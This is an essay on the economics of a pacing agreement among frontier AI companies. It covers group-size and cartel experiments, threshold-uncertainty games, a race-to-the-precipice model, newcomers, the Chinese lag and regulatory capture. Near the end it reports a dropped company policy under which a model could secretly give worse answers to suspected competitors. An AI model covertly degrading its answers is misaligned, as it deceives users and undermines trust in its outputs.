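At a return of 0.30, groups of eight again gave more than groups of four, 23 percent compared with 11. But at 0.75, pairs gave 72 percent, groups of three 55, groups of four 65 and groups of eight 49. All of them started between 71 and 77 percent. Pairs stayed near that level until the last round, while contributions in the larger groups fell over time, fastest in the groups of eight.

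So the smaller groups were better at sustaining cooperation, though they weren't more willing to cooperate at the start. One explanation that Nosenzo and colleagues discuss is the "bad apple" hypothesis. Many people will cooperate only as long as others do, so one person who never cooperates can lead the rest of a group to stop. If one person in ten never cooperates, a pair has a 19 percent chance of including at least one such person, a group of five has a 41 percent chance, and a group of eight has a 57 percent chance. Another explanation is that members of a small group are more likely to think their own free riding will discourage others from cooperating.

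Both explanations matter for the frontier companies, which have to keep up any restraint for years. A group of five is large enough for the bad-apple problem to be serious. The groups of three did worse than the groups of four, although chance could explain that difference, so one shouldn't expect each additional company to make cooperation worse by a predictable amount.

### Experiments with competing firms

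Market experiments resemble pacing more closely, because a firm that holds back can lose business to one that doesn't. In "Two are few and four are many", published in 2004, the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler compared markets of two, three, four and five firms. A student played each firm and repeatedly chose how much to produce, and more output lowered the price for everyone. Pairs often produced less than they would have if each firm had considered only its own profit in that round. This restraint disappeared as the number of firms rose, and firms in the larger markets tended to produce even more than self-interest would lead them to.

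When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let firms play for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly learned to hold back output, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions several other experiments in which smaller markets colluded more. In one of them, however, the difference between two and three firms was not significant when managers took part instead of students.

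These firms couldn't talk to one another, but frontier companies can. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how much difference communication makes. They put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each round, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price made all the sales. If firms tied, they split the sales.

In most of the markets, firms couldn't communicate for the first 29 rounds. For the next 24, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before choosing prices. Nothing forced them to keep any promises they made. The table gives the average selling price, leaving out the first five rounds.

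| Firms | Without talking | With talking | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

When firms couldn't talk, only pairs kept the price well above zero. Talking let even groups of eight do slightly better than silent pairs. Smaller groups still had an advantage, but the opportunity to talk mattered more than the number of firms. Five firms that could talk would probably fall between the six-firm result of 65 and the four-firm result of 81.

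*Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports a later experiment in which groups of two, four and six firms chose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. When firms could not communicate, groups of two again colluded more easily than larger groups, but the number of firms had no significant effect on the outcome once they could talk.

It is surprising that eight firms could cooperate at all in Fonseca and Normann's market. If n firms share the market at a high price, each gets 1/n of the profit in every round. A firm that charges slightly less gets the whole profit once, but then the others cut their prices and it gets nothing. Sharing is worth more only if the chance of another round is at least

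(n − 1) / n.

Firms that care only about money can keep prices high only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent for two firms, 80 percent for five and 87.5 percent for eight. In the experiment, that chance was 83 percent once the firms had played 20 rounds, so eight such firms should have undercut one another.

An AI company that broke a pacing agreement couldn't take all its rivals' customers overnight, so it would have less to gain by cheating than a firm in this experiment did. But the students saw every price as soon as the round ended, while an AI company may not learn for months that a rival has sped up.

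Two other results are relevant to an agreement that companies reach under unusual pressure, like the promises of September 2026. First, open discussion can have effects that outlast it. When four firms talked and then lost the ability to talk, their average price stayed at 67, compared with 6 for firms that had not yet talked. Second, cooperation was hard to repair. Once the price in a four-firm market had fallen below 99, it was still below 99 in the next round 88 percent of the time, even though the firms could discuss what had gone wrong. With eight firms, the figure was 95 percent.

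### Real cartels

The record doesn't clearly show that most real cartels have few members, which one would expect if small groups were much better at cooperating. As Fonseca and Normann recount, Richard Posner found in 1970 that a large proportion of the cartels he studied were in industries that weren't especially concentrated. George Hay and Daniel Kelley found in 1974 that larger groups often conspired too. In a 2006 survey of the research, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the likelihood of collusion.

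However, economists can study only the illegal cartels that firms chose to form and authorities caught. Two firms may be able to keep prices high without meeting, in which case they have little reason to risk a conspiracy. If the expected fine in Fonseca and Normann's experiment were equivalent to 50 points on the price, the average pair would gain less than the fine from talking, but the average group of four, six or eight would gain more. Pairs would then be missing from the list of cartels because they can cooperate without talking.

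Levenstein and Suslow's survey found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and some lasted for decades. That is mildly encouraging, because it is longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But the average again covers only the cartels that researchers know about, and companies can't tell in advance whether their agreement will collapse early.

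Real cartels also have to hide their agreements. If antitrust law allowed it, AI companies could publish a safety agreement, invite evaluators to check compliance and perhaps ask a court to enforce it. But cooperation is easier for cartels in one way, because their members see the extra income from higher prices each month, while a company that slows down gets only a lower chance of a disaster that might not have happened anyway.

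### Avoiding a disaster at an unknown threshold

Unlike the experiments so far, the one in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) involved a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

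Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided it. For another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all 20 suffered the loss. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the other groups, although they had proposed higher targets.

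The difference arises because a player can gain more by buying chips when the threshold is known. If everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips and nine players buy 15 each, the tenth can prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6 on the last 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would do better if everyone bought more, but each player does better by not buying expensive chips.

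By this arithmetic, a player would want to buy expensive chips in that range only if the loss were more than €95, rather than €15. A frontier company might be in that position if it expected a disaster to destroy it, but not if it expected a large fine and a bad year.

When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five gave less than they had pledged. Players have a reason to keep a pledge when they can see that breaking it will bring disaster on themselves, and an uncertain threshold removes most of that reason.

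Each group had ten people, twice the number of frontier companies, yet 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold succeeded, so having few members can't have been essential. The frontier companies have the advantage of being fewer, but they don't know how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

Better measurement of the threshold helps only if it is very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range of possible thresholds in the same game. According to the summary in Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, no group avoided the disaster when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but four groups in ten did when it was 145 to 155.

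Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a version closer to the AI companies' situation, in which groups of six made decisions over ten rounds and could see what the others did. Each player started with $40, and all of them would lose 90 percent of what they had left if the group's contributions didn't reach a threshold by the end. At first, some groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of them received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help.

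AI companies are a long way from that kind of precision, given how inconclusive Anthropic's tests have been. If the companies set a limit themselves, like the one on perplexity that Pachocki proposed, each would at least know what the others expected. But crossing the limit would not by itself cause a disaster, so the companies would need some other reason to respect it.

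## What new companies do to cooperation

In the experiments on group size, nobody could join a group once the game had started. In AI, however, a sixth frontier company could enter at any time, and a slowdown by the first five may encourage it to do so.

### How a newcomer can undo restraint

Every new company is another one to persuade. If each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, as in the earlier example, adding a fifth rival lowers the chance that all of them hold back from 41 percent to 33 percent. A new company is also another possible source of accidents, and it may be a worse one than the established companies because it has less to lose.

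Suppose a risky training run would add $20 billion to a company's value but has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it. An established company worth $500 billion should refuse if it cares only about money, because a 95 percent chance of being worth $520 billion is worth only $494 billion on average. A start-up worth $20 billion should accept, because a 95 percent chance of being worth $40 billion is worth $38 billion. The threat of lawsuits wouldn't deter the start-up, because the disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

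Slowing down can also attract newcomers. Suppose it costs a new company $30 billion to build a model as good as today's best. If the leaders keep racing, that model is out of date by the time it is ready and earns only $10 billion. If the leaders slow down, it is still competitive and earns $50 billion, partly from customers who are tired of waiting for the leaders' next models. The new company therefore enters only if the leaders slow down. Cartels have the same problem, because the high price that benefits their members also attracts outsiders.

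A newcomer that is still behind need not end an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind goes at full speed even when both firms are pacing. This adds no danger at first, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. The leaders lose some business in the meantime, but the agreement is at serious risk only if the newcomer catches up and then refuses to slow down.

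### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how the number of competitors affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

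A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team gains little by cutting corners if μ is high, because capabilities then differ so much that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to zero, cutting corners decides the race and nobody takes any precautions.

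In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so it gains s × e by winning in a rival's place. But the team also adds ε to the chance of a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

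s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, teams choose a safety level of 80 percent when there are five of them and 67 percent when there are six. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. This resembles Olson's point that each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the benefit from what they do.

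The table gives the chance of a disaster for the same values, depending on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. The figures are calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 6 | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 65% |

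More teams mean more danger in all three columns, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 6, the chance of a disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. The exception is narrow, though, because the chance rises to 3.8 percent with ten teams.

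Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured encouraging teams to merge, and thought that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. Reducing enmity between teams also increases safety. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.4, five teams that knew neither their own capabilities nor each other's would choose complete safety, and six would if it fell to 1/3. Friendlier relations among the companies could therefore offset the arrival of a new one.

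The model probably exaggerates some of the pressure on AI companies. It assumes a single race with one winner, but several companies can sell good AI systems at once. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, though a real company may win customers by being safer. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A new team therefore adds danger only by making the others less careful, and the model ignores accidents the new team might cause while losing.

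### Why knowing about rivals can raise the danger

The danger in the table is always lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. To see why knowledge can increase the danger, suppose everyone knows that the leading team's capability is 0.2 higher than the second team's, and enmity is again 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 60 percent, the second team could win with a level just under 40 percent. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3, so it would lower its safety level to win.

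To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 40 percent. The second team could then win only with its own safety at about 20 percent, and its payoff would be about 0.2 whether it won or not, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. A close race is therefore dangerous, and the top two teams are usually closer together when there are more teams.

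Disaster can become much more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With five teams and a μ of 6, the chance of a disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and 0.5 percent if each team knows only its own. It rises to 19 percent if every team knows everyone's, because a strong team can then see that a rival is close behind.

Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that openness makes pacing easier. Their result differs mainly because their firms can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses how careful to be only once, so a team that learns about a rival can't reward it for being careful or punish it for cheating. It learns only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any moment, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy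 could make trust harder if the teams needed an agreement.

To check whether a rival is keeping its promise, a company needs to know how fast the rival is moving, but not necessarily how capable its best model is. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed more than this check requires when they published loss figures, which help all readers, including newcomers that have promised nothing, judge how close the race is.

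### The companies that could join the frontier

Two of the five frontier companies are fairly new. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Together they had almost 30 percent of the five companies' computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Two other former OpenAI leaders have since started companies. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025.

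Worry about safety has encouraged some people to found new companies. A researcher who thinks the leading companies are careless has a reason to start a more careful one, but the new company then adds to the competition that made the others careless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the new company would improve safety only if it were careful enough, and won often enough, to make up for the precautions its rivals skipped in response.

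The cost of computing power keeps most start-ups away from the frontier, and it probably does more to keep the group of leading companies small than any agreement could. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model is in the billions of dollars and that computing power on that scale is increasingly scarce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A start-up would need to raise comparable amounts before it had comparable revenue.

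But following the leaders at a distance costs much less. In early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. He thought the Chinese companies' future depended on how many chips they could get. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that by July 2026, Chinese advances had put more pressure on American companies and left the US having to choose a direction for its AI policy.

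The leading open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Chinese developers have come this close with far less hardware. The Chinese chip maker Huawei was expected to reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports. Brookings, an American think tank, finds that Chinese developers partly make up for this with more efficient models and better engineering.

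Anthropic adds two less flattering explanations. It says Chinese companies get American computing power by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad, and that they use thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in these explanations. If they are right, the leaders' spending is helping the companies behind them make progress.

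The lag also limits how long a closed company's safeguards can protect the public. If a frontier model becomes able to help with serious cyberattacks in January, the company can filter dangerous requests. By about August, an open-weight model may be able to do the same, and a user who runs it privately can remove its safeguards.

### What the newcomers have promised

Basu's list of the six companies that signed the White House accord includes none of the start-ups or Chinese developers. The members of the Frontier Model Forum are all American. According to Fortune's (2026) description of the plan, only American companies were taking part in the voluntary government reviews of new models that President Trump ordered in June. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed the employees' statement on pacing, but his signature doesn't commit his company.

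Some Chinese companies have made other promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on safety teams and testing.

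Despite these promises, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and DeepSeek zeros in 2025, and xAI, which had also signed in Seoul, did only slightly better. Neither set of commitments limits how fast a company may advance, so a newcomer could keep all its promises and still make pacing harder.

### How much of a slowdown the American lead allows

Amodei accepts that competitors outside an agreement limit what the companies inside it can do. In September he wrote that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China and other authoritarian states allows, as Berkowitz reported. If they slowed down any further, he argued, Chinese projects that weren't slowing down would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

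Suppose the Chinese developers are six months behind and keep working at the American companies' full speed. If the American companies stop, the Chinese developers catch up in six months. If the American companies go at half speed, catching up takes a year, but they make six months of progress in that year, so they have still delayed by only six months. However they spread out the slowdown, the American companies can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is two to four times what a six-month lead would allow.

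American companies could delay longer if Chinese developers also slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If Chinese developers advanced at only 70 percent of full speed while American companies went at half speed, they would need two and a half years to catch up, and the American companies would have delayed by 15 months.

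Amodei therefore combines pacing with controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic argues for keeping the American lead, calling computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urging the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up.

The strongest reply to Amodei's limit, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), accepts that the United States needs an advantage but argues that its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. The American company could therefore use up its lead to work on safety and security and still keep pace with China using only part of its computing power.

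The United States could also run far more AI systems than China even if the two countries' models were equally good. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, and that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, so time spent on security could protect the lead.

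Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If five American companies split America's nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice what a single Chinese project would have with all of China's one unit. Antitrust law would make it hard for the American companies to respond by merging their efforts.

Parrack's argument also addresses fears about national security better than fears about accidents. If Chinese developers caught up and kept advancing, the most advanced model would belong to a company outside the agreement. The United States might still be stronger overall, but further restraint by American companies would do less to prevent a disaster. Those companies could use their extra computing power to regain the lead, but they would have to stop pacing to do so.

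Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

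The lead has also served as an argument against measures much milder than pacing. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his order on reviewing new models because he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune reported. China's exports of open-weight models make this argument more persuasive in Washington, even when the measure would delay American companies very little.

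Amodei's limit may also make an agreement with China harder. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons to take that view, but a Chinese company has little to gain from an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. It would probably want something in return, such as access to chips, which would shorten the American lead.

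### Whether safety rules would keep rivals out

Some critics worry that established companies will use safety as a convenient reason to keep newcomers out. David Sacks warned of such regulatory capture in September, and Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm backs AI start-ups.

Olson wrote that groups seeking both inclusive and exclusive goods would be ambivalent about new entrants. The frontier companies would like every newcomer to run safety tests, because an accident anywhere could hurt them all, but they would also like newcomers to have fewer customers. A demanding testing rule can achieve both, so a company's support for the rule doesn't show which result it wants more.

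A reputation for safety can be partly exclusive. Olson compared a higher price to membership of a select social club, which is worth less to the old members if the "top 400" becomes the top 4,000. Similarly, if customers choose a company because it is one of only three with a safety certificate, the certificate loses some of its commercial value once thirty companies have one, even though the public is safer.

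Even a rule that treats everyone alike can favour large companies. A rule that costs each company $50 million a year would take about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Karpf argues that Amodei has called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, because it would require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf would prefer that the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause, an approach he credits to Lina Khan, a former chair of the agency. A careful start-up would pay little under that approach, but a reckless one could go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

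Konwinski worries that a few private companies will decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have made its model secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Such a measure might slow a careless rival that was copying the model, but it would also hinder a careful one, and neither would know what had happened.

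In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the accusation of regulatory capture and presented Anthropic's support for regulation as part of a long effort to put caution ahead of speed. In November he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Altman answered that OpenAI would act on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. These answers help show that the companies are sincere, but they don't fully answer Karpf's objection, because a company that has already paid for a safety measure loses nothing when the law imposes the same cost on its rivals.

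A better defence is that some of Amodei's proposals would hurt the leaders most. A limit on how fast the frontier may advance would not restrict a newcomer until it reached the frontier, and would give it time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be less likely to ask for this limit than for expensive tests, controls on distillation and restrictions on chips, which Amodei also supports. The charge of capture is therefore stronger against those measures than against the limit.

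Lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exempt company can still do serious damage, for instance by fine-tuning an open-weight model for cyberattacks. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would leave a smaller gap in coverage than one based on revenue, but someone would still have to pay for the testing.

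The established companies could pay for those tests and offer them to newcomers free, along with their own filters. This would make the companies' claim to be acting for safety easier to believe. Konwinski wants to go further and create a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where outside scientists could study frontier models and look for mistakes. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest companies, so it could bring more people into safety research without necessarily adding another competitor to the race.
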